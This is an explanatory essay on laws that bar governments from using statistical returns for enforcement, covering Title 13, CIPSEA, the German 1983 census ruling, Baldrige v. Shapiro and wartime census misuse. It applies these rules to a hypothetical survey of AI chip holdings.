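# Legal Firewalls Between Government Statistics and Law Enforcement, and Whether Compute Statistics Could Have One

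## Why would a government promise not to use its own data to enforce the law?

A legal firewall between government statistics and law enforcement is a legal rule that lets officials collect information from people and firms to produce statistics, but bars anyone in government from using it to tax, regulate or prosecute them. The two main firewalls in the United States are Title 13 of the US Code, which governs the Census Bureau, and the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act (CIPSEA), which Congress first passed in 2002 to extend similar protection across federal agencies. Germany, the European Union and the United Nations have rules of the same kind.

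A government makes this promise to take away people's reason to lie when it collects statistics. It needs to know how many people live in each town, what its factories make and how many workers they employ, and often the only way to find out is to ask. But the same government also collects taxes, drafts soldiers and fines employers who break labour law. A factory owner who employs children illegally has a reason to leave them off the form. If enough people give false answers, the government's figures will be wrong, and so will the plans based on them.

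### Statistical and administrative data

*Federal Statistical Confidentiality and Business Data* (Anderson and Seltzer, 2009) separates the two kinds of data that governments collect. An agency collects administrative data to run a tax, a programme or a service, and it has to know whose data they are. A tax office, for example, can't bill a firm without knowing which profit that firm declared. An agency collects statistical data, such as census answers, to describe distributions, patterns and averages, and it needs names only to check and match records. The same fact can be either kind. A factory's head count is administrative data when the tax office uses it to work out payroll tax, and statistical data when a census office adds it to the head counts of other factories. Describing or analysing groups without identifying their members is a statistical purpose. A nonstatistical purpose is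 any use of identifiable data that affects a particular respondent's rights, privileges or benefits, including regulation and law enforcement.

The respondent is the person or organisation that supplies the data or that the data describe. Suppose a brickworks with forty workers receives a survey form from a census office. The completed form it sends back is its return. The office adds up the returns from every brickworks in the state and publishes the total number of workers in a table, called a tabulation.

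A return is usually in identifiable form, meaning a reader could reasonably infer, directly or indirectly, who the respondent is. Removing the name does not always prevent this. *Personal Privacy in an Information Society* (1977), the Privacy Protection Study Commission's report to President Carter, gives the example of a study of network television anchorwomen, an occupation so small that other details could identify a participant. Tabulations can also reveal what a respondent reported. If a county has only one brickworks, the county total for brickworks is that firm's own figure.

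Functional separation is the principle that data gathered for statistics or research must not be used to make decisions about the individuals or firms it describes. One of the Commission's examples was a Department of Labor study that follows the trainees in two job-training schemes for two years and publishes only tables. Under this principle, the department may close the worse scheme based on the tables, but it may not use a trainee's interview to decide whether she keeps her place.

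Data can still move the other way, from enforcement agencies to statisticians. The U.S. Census Bureau explains that US tax law lets the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax office, give it tax records for statistical work. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, list a few other recipients, including the Bureau of Economic Analysis. Title 13 bars the census from sending its data back. So if the brickworks reports forty workers to the census and thirty to the IRS, census staff who notice the mismatch may use it to improve their table, but they may not tell the IRS. This asymmetry makes sense because the two transfers affect the firm differently. The IRS already knows the figure it gives the census, and the census makes no decisions about the brickworks. A transfer back would give the IRS a fact that the firm had disclosed for another reason. Even so, the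 Commission wanted agencies to show a need and accept strict safeguards before identifiable administrative records moved to statisticians.

### Business returns and the 1910 census

The promise began with businesses. In 1880 Francis Amasa Walker, the superintendent of the census, publicly denied a rumour that his office was passing manufacturers' returns to the Bradstreet Commercial Agency, a credit-reporting firm, and pledged that their confidence "will be held inviolable at this office". Anderson and Seltzer think businesses in that period feared the press and private publishers, since the federal government regulated too little to be much of a threat. Australian statisticians already recognised that mixing data collection with enforcement would spoil the data, and they were willing to destroy individual forms to keep them confidential.

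By the turn of the century the federal government had become a threat too. Congress had authorised antitrust investigations and the regulation of railway rates, and in 1903 it brought the Census Bureau into a new Department of Commerce and Labor. The department also housed the Bureau of Corporations, which investigated large companies, and officials there wanted to see the manufacturers' census returns. Walter Willcox, who recalled the episode in 1914 and acknowledged that his memory might be at fault, wrote that the head of the department ordered the census director to open the files. The director refused because his office had promised respondents confidentiality. The dispute went to the cabinet, which decided that the government should not use the returns in this way.

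Congress then limited how the government could use answers to the 1910 census. Under section 24 of the U.S. Congress' *1909 Census Act* (1909), a factory or mine owner who refused to answer, or who lied, risked a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. Section 25 allowed officials to use these compulsory answers only for statistical purposes, barred them from publishing anything that identified an establishment, and let only sworn census employees read the individual returns.

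Section 25 covered only what businesses supplied under section 24. Households also had to answer or face a $100 fine, but their answers had much weaker protection. A census employee who disclosed them without permission committed a crime, yet section 32 let the director, at his discretion, send certified copies of population and farm returns to any state governor or court of record that asked in writing.

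President William Howard Taft promised households much more than the statute did. In his proclamation of March 1910, which the Bureau sent to newspapers according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *1910 Census Proclamation*, he declared that the census had "nothing to do with taxation", that it would not be used to find soldiers or jurors or to enforce laws at any level of government, and that nobody could be harmed by answering. The gap between the proclamation and the statute mattered during the First World War, when officials argued that Taft's words did not have the force of law. Later presidents repeated the promise and lengthened the list. The Truman Library's *Seventeenth Decennial Census* reproduces the 1950 proclamation, which also rules out using individual answers for investigation, regulation, school attendance and immigration control.

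### From census practice to general principle

For most of the century, functional separation was a custom of census offices, and it depended on which agency held the data. In 1977 the Commission proposed making it a rule for all research and statistics that the federal government ran or funded. It recommended that Congress forbid anyone to use such records in identifiable form for a decision or action directly affecting the person described, unless that person agreed or the decision was part of the research itself. For borderline cases such as programme evaluation, the Commission proposed that an inquiry count as research only if the people running it gain nothing from knowing who particular individuals are. Otherwise, they must not promise confidentiality. The recommendations did not cover data about firms, because the Commission defined an "individual" as a citizen or permanent resident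 of the United States.

The strictest example comes from West Germany, where the government planned a full census for 1983. Citizens' groups called for a boycott, and a number of people brought constitutional complaints. The census law let municipalities compare the answers with their civil registers, the official lists of who lives where, and correct the registers. The judges struck down this provision even though the law also barred officials from using that information to take any measure against a person.

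In its *Judgment of the First Senate of 15 December 1983* (1983), the Federal Constitutional Court objected to what could happen after registration offices used census answers to correct their records. The offices had to share their data with other authorities, so a citizen filling in the form could not foresee who would use the answer, or for what. The court found that the law sought to combine "generally incompatible" purposes, and that a ban on harmful use "falls short" of repairing that. The judges upheld the census questions and the duty to answer them, and they accepted transfers of records without names and addresses to scientists.

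In the judgment, the court also explained why statistics in particular need a firewall. Ordinarily, the court held, a state that compels people to hand over personal data must specify in advance exactly what it will use them for. It cannot do that with a census, because planners will use the figures in ways that nobody can list beforehand. Strict confidentiality and early removal of names make up for the missing limit. A legislature that wants data for both statistics and administration has to say so plainly, name each use and protect people against incriminating themselves. The right behind these rules, which the court called informational self-determination, does not block censuses as such. The judges found the rules for the 2011 census compatible with it, according to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Press Release No. 74/2018* (2018).

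International rules cover firms as well as people. Principle 6 of the United Nations principles on official statistics requires agencies to keep individual data "strictly confidential" and to use them only for statistical purposes, "whether they refer to natural or legal persons". The text dates back to a decision that UNECE, the UN's regional commission for Europe, adopted in April 1992, according to its *Confidentiality Aspects of Data Integration* (2009). The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 223/2009* (2009) also protects both households and businesses, and treats them as identifiable if a third party could work out who they are by any means it might reasonably use. The EU's *Regulation (EU) 2024/3018* (2024) gave statistical offices access to more data. Its preamble calls on public bodies to open their administrative records to statisticians free of charge and foresees penalties for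 private companies that withhold data. It also repeats that statistical data should "never" support a decision about a particular person.

### The arguments for and against

Two arguments support the principle, and they do not apply equally to everyone. The first concerns accuracy. The German judges reasoned that people who doubt the promise may not answer truthfully, that distrust would in time make them less willing to cooperate at all, and that the state would then be unable to plan. The National Academies' *Protection of the Confidentiality of Data Providers’ Information* reports that a credible pledge "is considered essential" for high response rates and accurate answers, which reflects professional consensus more than a measured effect. If the argument is right, an enforcement agency that uses survey returns as evidence wins some cases once but damages every later survey, including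 the ones it relies on itself. The argument applies to companies as well as people.

The second argument is that it is unfair to use people's survey answers against them. A respondent gets little or nothing for answering. The Commission described him as revealing information "less for his own than for society's benefit", and thought it wrong for that information to be used against him. This is more unfair where the law compels the answer, as in 1909, because the state would be using the threat of prison to extract evidence for its own prosecutions. The National Academies go further and hold that breaking a pledge to a person shows a lack of respect even if no harm follows. The argument is stronger for individuals' answers than for a large corporation's payroll figures, and the German court based its version on the right of personality.

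Both arguments face the objection that a government should not ignore evidence it already holds. Officials who have a return that points to a crime and do nothing are protecting the offender at the expense of victims who never agreed to the arrangement. A 1973 US government report, archived by the privacy group EPIC, describes a New Jersey prosecutor who subpoenaed records of a federally funded income experiment because he suspected that families were hiding the payments from the county welfare department. The contractor had promised confidentiality but found that it had no legal ground for refusing. The Commission recounts another case, in which federal health officials wanted identifiable records from the National Center for Health Statistics to check whether the consent procedures for sterilisation were adequate. The Center declined, and the secretary of the department did not overrule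 it. The check would presumably have served the patients, so secrecy may have harmed the people it was supposed to protect. The Commission conceded that some demands of this sort are "difficult to deny as a matter of public policy", and it proposed narrow exceptions, for instance to prevent imminent physical injury or to investigate the researchers themselves.

Defenders of the firewall can answer that the evidence exists only because of the promise. If the brickworks had expected its return to reach the IRS, it would have written thirty, and the government would have had no evidence to set aside. They can add that the firewall protects only the return, so a tax inspector who suspects the firm can still demand its payroll records. Both answers are good up to a point. The first is only as strong as the accuracy argument, because the government gains nothing by protecting a respondent who would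 have told the truth anyway. The second fails when only the return would have made the inspector suspicious.

### Compute

Compute is the processing capacity that developers use to train and run AI systems. It can be counted in chips, in chip-hours (one chip running for one hour) or in arithmetic operations, the usual measure for the size of a training run. A government might want totals to plan electricity supply, to follow investment, or to see how much capacity lies within its borders and how fast the largest training runs are growing. It also regulates the firms that could supply these figures. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces export controls, including those on advanced AI chips. A statistical return listing how many chips a firm owns and where it keeps them would interest BIS investigators as well as statisticians. BIS and the Census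 Bureau are both part of the Commerce Department.

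## What exactly do Title 13 and CIPSEA forbid?

Section 9(a), the main confidentiality rule in the U.S. Code's *Title 13*, binds the Secretary of Commerce and every officer and employee of the Commerce Department and its bureaus, so it covers export-control agents at BIS as well as statisticians. People covered by the rule may not use a respondent's information except for the statistical purposes for which the respondent supplied it. They may not publish anything that would let someone identify the data of a particular establishment or individual. And they may not let anyone except the department's sworn officers and employees examine individual returns.

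If a county has only one brickworks, the ban on publication stops the Census Bureau from publishing the county total. The ban on access stops a census clerk from showing the brickworks' return to an IRS agent. The ban on use matters most inside the Commerce Department, where the ban on access is weaker. Older census law referred to the Census Office, but when Congress rewrote the title in 1954, it substituted the whole department, partly to match a 1950 reorganisation. Read literally, section 9 lets a sworn BIS employee look at a return, though one could argue that "sworn" means sworn in as census staff. The employee may not use the return for enforcement, but an investigator who has seen it can often find other evidence of the same facts.

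None of the exceptions in section 9(a) is for law enforcement. They cover copies and tables that the Bureau supplies under section 8, local officials who check address lists under section 16, data exchanges with other statistical agencies under chapter 10, and two 1997 provisions on particular censuses.

Section 214 of Title 13 makes it a crime for current and former census employees, sworn staff and local census liaisons to publish or communicate information that section 9 protects. The maximum penalty is five years in prison, a $5,000 fine, or both. Congress raised it in 1976 from two years and $1,000. The crime covers only passing information on, so an official who kept a return to himself and used it to choose whom to investigate would break section 9 but not commit the crime in section 214.

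Title 13 promises companies secrecy but also requires them to answer. Under section 224, a company official who refuses to answer faces a fine of up to $500, and one who wilfully gives a false answer faces up to $10,000. Congress removed the prison terms for both in 1976. For surveys between full censuses, section 225 allows these penalties only if the questions are of a kind that a full census asks, the department publishes its reasons for needing the answers, and any new survey gets thirty days' public notice. If the Bureau runs such a survey more than once a year, the penalties do not apply. A quarterly survey of AI chips would therefore be voluntary in practice, although section 9 would still protect the answers.

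### File copies and the detriment clause

A firm normally keeps a file copy of the report it sends to the Census Bureau. In 1961, in a case about the St. Regis Paper Company, the Supreme Court held that the government could obtain these copies from the firm, and Congress effectively overturned the decision the next year, as Anderson and Seltzer recount. Section 9(a) now forbids any federal agency or official to require a file copy, except the Secretary of Commerce when carrying out Title 13. File copies are also immune from legal process, and nobody may use one as evidence in a judicial or administrative proceeding unless the respondent consents. Without this rule, an investigator could bypass the Census Bureau and get the report from the firm.

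Section 8(c) covers only information the Bureau furnishes "under this section", which means copies of a respondent's own return and tables or special compilations that do not disclose anyone's answers. It forbids anyone to use that information "to the detriment of any respondent or other person to whom such information relates", except to prosecute violations of Title 13. Section 9 protects the original return. Section 214 punishes only disclosures that section 9 prohibits, so a customer who bought a table and used it to harm the people it described would violate section 8(c) without committing a crime under section 214.

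Until 1976, section 8 also contained a later version of the 1909 rule on governors and courts. It let the Secretary decide whether to give governors, courts and private individuals data from the population, agriculture and housing schedules for "genealogical and other proper purposes". Congress removed that power in the same act that raised the penalties.

### *Baldrige v. Shapiro*

The 1980 census showed that Essex County, New Jersey, and the city of Denver had lost population during the 1970s. Officials in both places believed the Census Bureau had recorded occupied homes as vacant, and they could lose federal grants and seats in legislatures because of a low count. To check, both sought the Bureau's master address list. Essex County requested it under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request federal records. Denver sued and requested it through discovery, the stage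 of a lawsuit in which each side can demand relevant documents from the other.

These were sympathetic requests. The local officials had no interest in punishing anyone and wanted the list for a statistical purpose, to correct a count. The Bureau had first compiled the list from commercial mailing lists and postal checks. The trial judge in Denver had ordered the Bureau to remove names and the city's staff to swear an oath of secrecy, and had let Bureau officials accompany the staff as they checked addresses. Two appeals courts reached opposite results, and the dispute went to the Supreme Court.

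In *Baldrige v. Shapiro* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously refused both requests. FOIA exempts records that another statute requires an agency to withhold, and the Court held that sections 8(b) and 9(a) leave the Bureau no discretion to disclose the data. It found that Congress had protected the raw data as well as respondents' identities, and that the address list counted as raw data because the Bureau had updated it with answers from householders and their neighbours. The Court also held that the same sections create a privilege against discovery, so a litigant cannot obtain the information even if he needs it to win.

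Chief Justice Burger based his reasoning on how respondents would see a disclosure. People who had answered in confidence would not care why the Bureau had released their answers. Denver's staff might have knocked on the doors of people who had told the Bureau that a neighbouring flat was empty, and even if the released records contained no names, the Bureau would have appeared to break its word.

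The ruling is strong authority against a journalist or a private litigant. It is weaker evidence of what would happen if a prosecutor or a federal regulator asked, since neither Essex County nor Denver was enforcing a law. The Court also described the 1929 census act as leaving the director no discretion to release data, but the notes to the U.S. Code show that the Secretary kept some discretion under section 8 until 1976. Because the Court was only interpreting a statute, Congress could change the rule. It did so in 1994, when it allowed local census liaisons to see address information, subject to the same ban and criminal penalty as census employees.

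### CIPSEA's definitions and bans

Title 13 does not protect data that other agencies collect under their own laws. Before 2002, some of these agencies, including the Bureau of Labor Statistics, relied on policy statements, court precedents and custom to keep data confidential, according to the National Academies. In 1997 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that coordinates federal statistics, issued an order telling respondents that the government would not use their answers against them "unless otherwise compelled by law", an exception that could include a subpoena.

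The *Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act of 2002* put the promise into statute. A law that took effect in 2019 replaced it with a similar version, now in *Title 44* of the U.S. Code. Section 3561 defines statistical purpose, nonstatistical purpose and respondent. Developing methods and resources for statistics counts as a statistical purpose, so an agency may use this year's returns to choose next year's sample. Releasing data collected under a confidentiality pledge in response to a FOIA request counts as a nonstatistical purpose, so an agency can keep a pledged return from a journalist without repeating the argument in *Baldrige*. The subject of the data is a respondent as well as the supplier, so a cloud operator becomes a respondent when its landlord reports that the operator leases half a data centre.

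Under section 3572, when an agency acquires data under a pledge of confidentiality and for exclusively statistical purposes, its officers, employees and agents may use them only for statistical purposes. The agency may disclose the data in identifiable form for any other use only if the respondent gives informed consent, the head of the agency approves and no other law forbids the disclosure. The 2019 version also requires the agency to protect the data "in accordance with such pledge", which should bind it to any promise that goes beyond the statute's requirements.

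CIPSEA's criminal penalty is up to five years in prison, a fine of up to $250,000, or both. It applies to officers, employees and agents who have taken an oath and who wilfully disclose information to someone not entitled to it, knowing that the law prohibits the disclosure. Section 214 of Title 13 has no such wording about knowledge and intent. Like Title 13, CIPSEA makes disclosure a crime but not misuse inside the agency. It also provides no compensation for a firm whose return is leaked.

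Title 13 remains the stricter law where both could apply. Under section 3564, CIPSEA preserves stronger protections in other statutes and does not authorize the release of census data for nonstatistical purposes. An ordinary CIPSEA respondent can consent to disclosure, but a firm's consent alone would not remove the protection of Title 13's section 9 from the return that the Census Bureau holds.

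CIPSEA also builds in functional separation by requiring data sharing in only one direction. Under section 3581 of Title 44 of the U.S. Code, federal agencies must, as far as practicable, give a statistical agency the data it requests, unless a statute leaves them no discretion to share. The statistical agency does not have to share its own data in return. Section 3576 lets the Census Bureau, the Bureau of Economic Analysis and the Bureau of Labor Statistics exchange identifiable business data under written agreements, but only for statistical purposes. Staff who receive the data face the penalties that apply at the agency that collected them.

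CIPSEA has weak points too. Under the re-enacted version, an inconsistent law passed after 17 December 2002 overrides CIPSEA to the extent of the inconsistency, so a later Congress could weaken the pledge without mentioning it. The National Academies describe one existing exception, Section 508 of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, which allows the Attorney General to ask a court for identifiable records of the National Center for Education Statistics in terrorism cases. Nobody had used it at the time of their review.

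### Who may give the pledge

Section 3572 of CIPSEA covers data that any executive agency, not just a statistical one, acquires under a pledge to use it for exclusively statistical purposes. In principle, even BIS could run a survey of AI chips on these terms. Its enforcement staff could not use the answers, and employees who handled them would risk prison for passing them on. However, a cloud operator might not believe such a pledge from the office that polices its chip purchases.

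Some powers and duties belong only to statistical agencies, which OMB recognizes if their activities are predominantly statistical. There are 16, including the Census Bureau, the Bureau of Economic Analysis and the Energy Information Administration (EIA), but not BIS. A statistical agency may appoint contractors and outside researchers as agents, who must agree in writing to obey the law and who face the same penalties as staff. If it also collects data for nonstatistical purposes, it must distinguish them from its statistical data and warn the public before collecting them. For example, CIPSEA protects only the EIA data that the agency acquires under a pledge and designates for exclusively statistical use.

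### Lying to the survey

CIPSEA directly allows an agency to share data collected under a confidentiality pledge with law enforcement for only one purpose, which is prosecuting someone for giving the collecting agency false statistical information. Under 44 U.S.C. § 3564(g), the collecting agency may, but need not, share the data if a statute sets a criminal or civil penalty for the false answer and no other federal law forbids the disclosure.

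This exception fits the firewall's purpose. Suppose a cloud operator bought some of its chips in violation of export controls. If it reports all of them truthfully, the return cannot be used against it in an export case. If it hides them, the return can be used against it in a case about the lie. Answering honestly is therefore safer, at least on paper. But a prosecutor in a case about the lie may have to show the return in open court, and section 3564(g) has no rule for keeping the figures from other officials after that.

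### The Trust Regulation

Since 2019, section 3563 has required statistical agencies to produce relevant, timely and accurate statistics, to be objective, and to protect respondents' trust by keeping their answers confidential and using them only for statistics. Other agencies must "enable, support, and facilitate" this work. The Office of Management and Budget's *Fundamental Responsibilities of Recognized Statistical Agencies and Units* (2024), known as the Trust Regulation, sets out these duties in detail and took effect on 10 December 2024.

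The duties are older than the rule, and the Congressional Research Service traces them to an earlier OMB policy directive. FedScoop reported that the final rule was mostly unchanged from the draft of August 2023. The Chief Statistician, who leads the statistical office at OMB, said in an Office of Management and Budget statement (2024) that putting the responsibilities into practice "requires clear rules". The regulation adds binding requirements for the 16 agencies and their parent departments. The requirements on departments matter because a statistical agency usually depends on a department that also regulates. The rule has sections on confidentiality and compliance review. It creates no new crime, since the penalties are in section 3572. A survey that BIS ran itself would fall outside most of the rule.

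The OMB rule appears to be still in force. The National Academies' *Principles and Practices for a Federal Statistical Agency* (2025) lists it among the authorities that govern federal statistics, and an online copy of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Responsibilities of Recognized Statistical Agencies and Units* includes all nine of its sections. Neither source shows how closely agencies follow it.

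### Six requests for one return

Suppose a cloud operator reports that it owns 40,000 AI chips, either in an annual Census Bureau survey under Title 13 or in an EIA survey under a CIPSEA pledge. The table shows how each law, as written, applies to that report.

| Who asks, or for what | Census Bureau return, Title 13 | EIA return, CIPSEA pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Antitrust lawyers | No | No, unless the firm consents, the agency head approves and no other law forbids it |
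| Export-control agent at BIS | No enforcement use; right to look at it arguable | No, with the same exception for consent |
| Congressional committee | No exception for Congress in section 9 | Only for a statistical purpose, such as overseeing the survey |
| Journalist, under FOIA | No, after *Baldrige* | No; FOIA release is a nonstatistical purpose |
| Private litigant | No, after *Baldrige* | No, on the wording of section 3572 |
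| Prosecutor of false answers | Yes, for violations of Title 13 | Yes, if a statute penalises the lie and the EIA agrees |
| The firm's file copy | Immune from legal process; no use as evidence without consent | No immunity |
| The firm's ordinary business records | Not covered | Not covered |
| Maximum penalty for illegal disclosure | 5 years, $5,000 | 5 years, $250,000 |

The antitrust lawyers, who think the operator is hoarding chips to starve its rivals, get nothing from either agency unless the operator agrees to let the EIA release its return. An operator with a small market share might want that. Under CIPSEA the lawyers can also demand the firm's own copy of the return, but under Title 13 they cannot. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *St. Regis* that courts should read statutory privileges narrowly to avoid suppressing good evidence, and a court that followed this approach would probably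 not add an immunity that Congress left out of CIPSEA.

The export-control agent has a stronger case for seeing a return held by the Census Bureau than one held by the EIA, even though the Census Bureau's law is stricter. The Census Bureau belongs to his own department, so he can argue that he may see the return. The EIA belongs to the Energy Department, and giving him the return for an investigation would plainly breach section 3572. The export filings that the Census Bureau also collects under Title 13 follow separate rules.

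The committee's access depends on its purpose. Section 3564(i) leaves Congress free to obtain pledged data for a statistical purpose, so a committee asking whether the EIA counts chips competently could see the 40,000 figure, but a committee investigating the operator could not rely on that clause. CIPSEA's criminal penalty applies to the collecting agency's officers, employees and agents, so it would not normally cover a committee aide who leaked the return. If the committee subpoenaed the firm's file copy of a census return, the firm could cite the immunity from legal process, though section 9 does not mention congressional subpoenas.

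The journalist can still ask the operator for its number, and the operator is free to publish it, because both laws bind officials and not the respondent. The journalist can't compel the operator to hand over anything, but a rival suing the operator can use discovery to demand its file copy of the return. The rival can't get a return filed under a confidentiality pledge from the EIA without litigating section 3572, which *Baldrige* did not interpret.

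Now suppose that the operator really owned 60,000 chips. Under Title 13 the maximum fine for the false answer is $10,000, far less than the price of the 20,000 hidden chips. The fine would not apply if the Census Bureau had asked quarterly. The prosecutor can use the original return, but he can't use the operator's file copy of a census return without the operator's consent, because the ban on using file copies as evidence has no exception for false answers. In the EIA case he first needs a statute that penalises false answers to that survey, because CIPSEA gives him a way to obtain the return but sets no penalty for answering falsely.

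He would also have to prove that the true number was 60,000, using invoices, asset registers, leases and power bills. Neither law protects these records. The antitrust lawyers, the BIS agent, the committee and the litigant can all seek them from the operator under their existing powers, and may work out the number without seeing the return. Such records are not always easy to distinguish from a file copy of the return. Title 13 protects "copies of census reports", and a court might or might not extend that to the spreadsheet an employee built to fill in the form.

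## What happened to census records in the two world wars?

The confidentiality rule in Title 13 goes back to the 1929 census act. Before then, American households had only the weak protection of the 1909 act, which left the census director largely free to release their answers. Officials used those answers against people during the First World War and for several years afterwards.

### Draft evaders, deportations and child labour

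When the United States entered the First World War in 1917, it ordered men of certain ages to register for military service. The 1910 census had recorded everyone's age. *Census Confidentiality and Privacy*, the U.S. Census Bureau's own history, describes how Bureau staff sent transcripts of individual records to the Justice Department and local draft boards, especially after officials had arrested a man for evading the draft. They did this despite Taft's promise that the census had nothing to do with army service. Some transcripts helped the men themselves, since a man who did not know his exact age could request his own record to find out whether he had to register.

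The legal justification was weak. A June 1917 opinion, which the Bureau's history credits to the Solicitor General, held that the director could give names and ages to draft officials because it did not appear that anyone "would be harmed". This reasoning seems to rest on the assumption that enforcing the law against someone does not harm him, though a record showing that an arrested man was twenty-three could help to convict him.

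The requests continued after the war. In 1920, while that year's census was still under way, the Justice Department asked census officials in Toledo, Ohio, for people's answers about citizenship to use in deportation cases. Government lawyers again left the decision to the director, but advised him that he could consider whether the request would interfere with the count. In 1921 the Bureau compiled lists of names and addresses for states and local institutions campaigning against illiteracy.

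Anderson and Seltzer report that in 1922 the census director, William Steuart, admitted in a letter that his office was "regularly furnishing" children's ages to the federal tax office. Congress had taxed businesses that employed child labour, and the tax office needed workers' ages to enforce the tax. By then a factory's own census return was confidential but parents' answers were not, so the tax office could use the household census against the factory. Steuart disliked the practice, but no statute required him to stop.

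In 1929 Congress, with the support of census officials, extended to individuals the legal protection that had covered businesses since 1909, with the same bans on use, publication and access. The act also forbade, in words much like those now in Title 13, using the information to the detriment of the people it described. *Discussion*, Anderson and Seltzer's 2006 reply to an article by a Census Bureau official, quotes the act's main provisions.

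The first test of the new act came in 1930, when the Women's Bureau, a Labor Department office with no law-enforcement purpose, asked for the names, addresses, occupations and employment status of women living in Rochester, New York. The Attorney General advised that the act forbade disclosing this information. The Census Bureau then routinely refused law-enforcement and security agencies too, including investigators who wanted to check the addresses that suspects in drug and immigration cases had given as alibis.

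### How the government lifted the protection

In late 1939 the Justice Department and the military intelligence agencies drafted an amendment to open census records, including individual returns, to the FBI and to army and navy intelligence. It covered espionage and "other matters relating to the national defense", and it left the decision to the Attorney General or the secretary of either service. FBI director J. Edgar Hoover said in 1940 that the proposal arose because the Census Bureau had repeatedly refused outright to provide information, including in a case involving a Japanese American. His complaint is good evidence that the 1929 act was protecting census records.

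The census director, William Lane Austin, led the opposition. The 1940 census was months away, and opponents warned that the amendment would reduce the response to it and be unwise in an election year. On the advice of his budget director, President Franklin Roosevelt agreed not to put the bill before Congress.

Roosevelt won re-election, and early in 1941 his administration forced Austin to retire. Austin's successor, J. C. Capt, was a political administrator who had handled patronage appointments for the 1940 census. Within days of his confirmation he revived the idea. A milder bill went to the Senate. It would have let the Secretary of Commerce release individual census reports for "the national defense program" under rules approved by the president. The Senate passed it in August 1941, but a suspicious House committee was still holding it up when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December.

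Four days after the attack, Capt proposed an executive order to get around the 1929 act. That effort failed, and the budget director also refused to include a repeal in the administration's draft of a large war-powers bill. Capt persisted, and in February 1942 Commerce Secretary Jesse Jones sent the House Judiciary Committee an amendment, which it quickly approved. *The New York Times* reported that some agencies wanted the data to find Japanese people who had escaped evacuation orders. In March, a senator from Vermont told a hearing that the army could compare its list of evacuees with the names and addresses in the census.

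The amendment became section 1402 of the Second War Powers Act, which Roosevelt approved on 27 March 1942. It allowed the Secretary of Commerce to give any of his department's records to any government agency whose head asked for them in writing "for use in connection with the conduct of the war". It applied "notwithstanding any other provision of law" and covered records "now or hereafter" in the department's possession, including the answers people had given in 1940, when the law still guaranteed that only sworn census employees would read their returns. Section 1402 overrode the 1929 act without repealing it, so the act's ordinary rules applied again when the section lapsed in March 1947.

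A later Congress can lift a statutory firewall for data that an agency has already collected, and respondents can't take their answers back. The firewall also depends on the agency's leaders. Austin and Capt inherited the same law, but Austin fought to keep it and Capt spent a year trying to remove it. Destroying identifiable records is one of the few protections that does not depend on what the next Congress does, because a later law can't expose returns that no longer exist. Anderson and Seltzer repeat a second-hand story about Ethelbert Stewart, who ran the Bureau of Labor Statistics in the 1920s. Stewart is supposed to have answered "You do, and I'll burn them first" when a congressional chairman threatened to subpoena his figures on individual car makers.

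Roosevelt's Executive Order 9157, of 9 May 1942, set the procedure for requests under section 1402. If a request was "of a statistical character", the agency had to send a copy to the Division of Statistical Standards in the Bureau of the Budget, the forerunner of OMB. The Commerce Department then had to tell the division what it had done. Agencies did not have to send the division copies of requests for nonstatistical purposes, such as a list of names for an investigation. The order therefore gave outside officials no notice of the disclosures most likely to hurt someone.

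### The 1942 tabulations

The Census Bureau began helping the war agencies before section 1402 existed. On 9 December 1941 it produced a report on the Japanese population of the United States and its territories, according to a *New York Times* article quoted by the Future of Freedom Foundation, a libertarian think tank. In January 1942 the Bureau's advisory committee discussed the counts of Japanese Americans that the Bureau was releasing to military intelligence. The counts were broken down by census tract, a small district within a city or county. At the meeting, Capt volunteered to give the defence authorities "further means of checking individuals" if they wanted the names of people who were missing.

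In February 1942 Roosevelt signed Executive Order 9066, which the army used to remove people of Japanese ancestry, many of them American citizens, from the West Coast and confine them in camps. The Census Bureau sent a statistician to California to help. He asked for a duplicate set of punch cards on Japanese Americans and used them to produce tables much faster than the normal publication schedule allowed. The army published its account in 1943 as DeWitt's *Final Report, Japanese Evacuation from the West Coast, 1942*. Vincent Barabba, a later census director, wrote in a 1980 memo that the government's report on the evacuation described the 1940 census data as the most important single source of information for the removal and resettlement.

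The tables contained no names, but they showed how many Japanese Americans lived in each small area, in some places down to the city block. In LAist's *Yes, the Census Bureau Helped Make the Japanese American Internment Possible*, Kenneth Prewitt, who directed the Bureau from 1998, explains that the army could find large numbers of Japanese Americans without names because the counts showed which blocks to go to.

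Whether this was lawful depends on which part of the 1929 act one reads. The Bureau could argue that it had identified nobody and shown nobody's return to an outsider, and it published nearly all the same figures in ordinary census volumes in 1943. The ban on detriment is a harder problem for the Bureau, because the army used the information to take people from their homes, which plainly harmed the people it described. A lawyer could still reply that the clause protected individual answers and not anonymous totals. Section 1402 does not settle the matter, because it did not protect anything the Bureau released before 27 March.

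It is also unclear whether the army received names. Six days before section 1402 became law, Capt sent a telegram to Calvert Dedrick, the Bureau statistician who had the central role in its work with the army, telling him to be prompt and practical "without being hampered by old Bureau habits, precedents, and practices". Capt came close to telling him to ignore the firewall, but the telegram does not prove that Dedrick released anyone's record. In 2006 Anderson and Seltzer thought that the jury was "still out", and noted that some of their own evidence suggested that the army had not used individual records.

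A later exchange makes the Bureau's position look weaker. Kincannon (2009), in *Comment on Article by Anderson and Seltzer*, cites two lists of the Bureau's war work dated 4 December 1942. Kincannon, who directed the Bureau from 2002 to 2008, writes that the lists contain disclosures of individual-level data on both people and businesses. They cover the twelve months from December 1941, so the Bureau was already giving out some personal records in the year of the removal. Kincannon doesn't say whose records they were, or whether the Bureau released any before March 1942, when it still had no legal authority to do so.

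Even if no names changed hands, the 1942 tables show a gap in the usual idea of a firewall. The rules on access and publication protect the individual return. Under them, a total counts as safe once nobody can work out a particular person's answer from it. But the army had decided to remove a whole group, and for that it needed to know where the group lived, not anything about a particular person.

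Anderson and Seltzer propose a separate category for this kind of table. They call national or large-area totals macro data and individual records micro data. Between them is meso data, totals for areas so small that an official can use them to find and target a vulnerable group. They argue that statistical agencies have a special duty to prevent such targeting. They were answering an article by Hermann Habermann, the Bureau's deputy director, who argued that all government statistics help some people and hurt others because they determine how money is divided. Anderson and Seltzer accept this for grant formulas, but reply that a table that helps soldiers find people by race has nothing to do with dividing costs and benefits, and turns a statistical office into part of a surveillance system.

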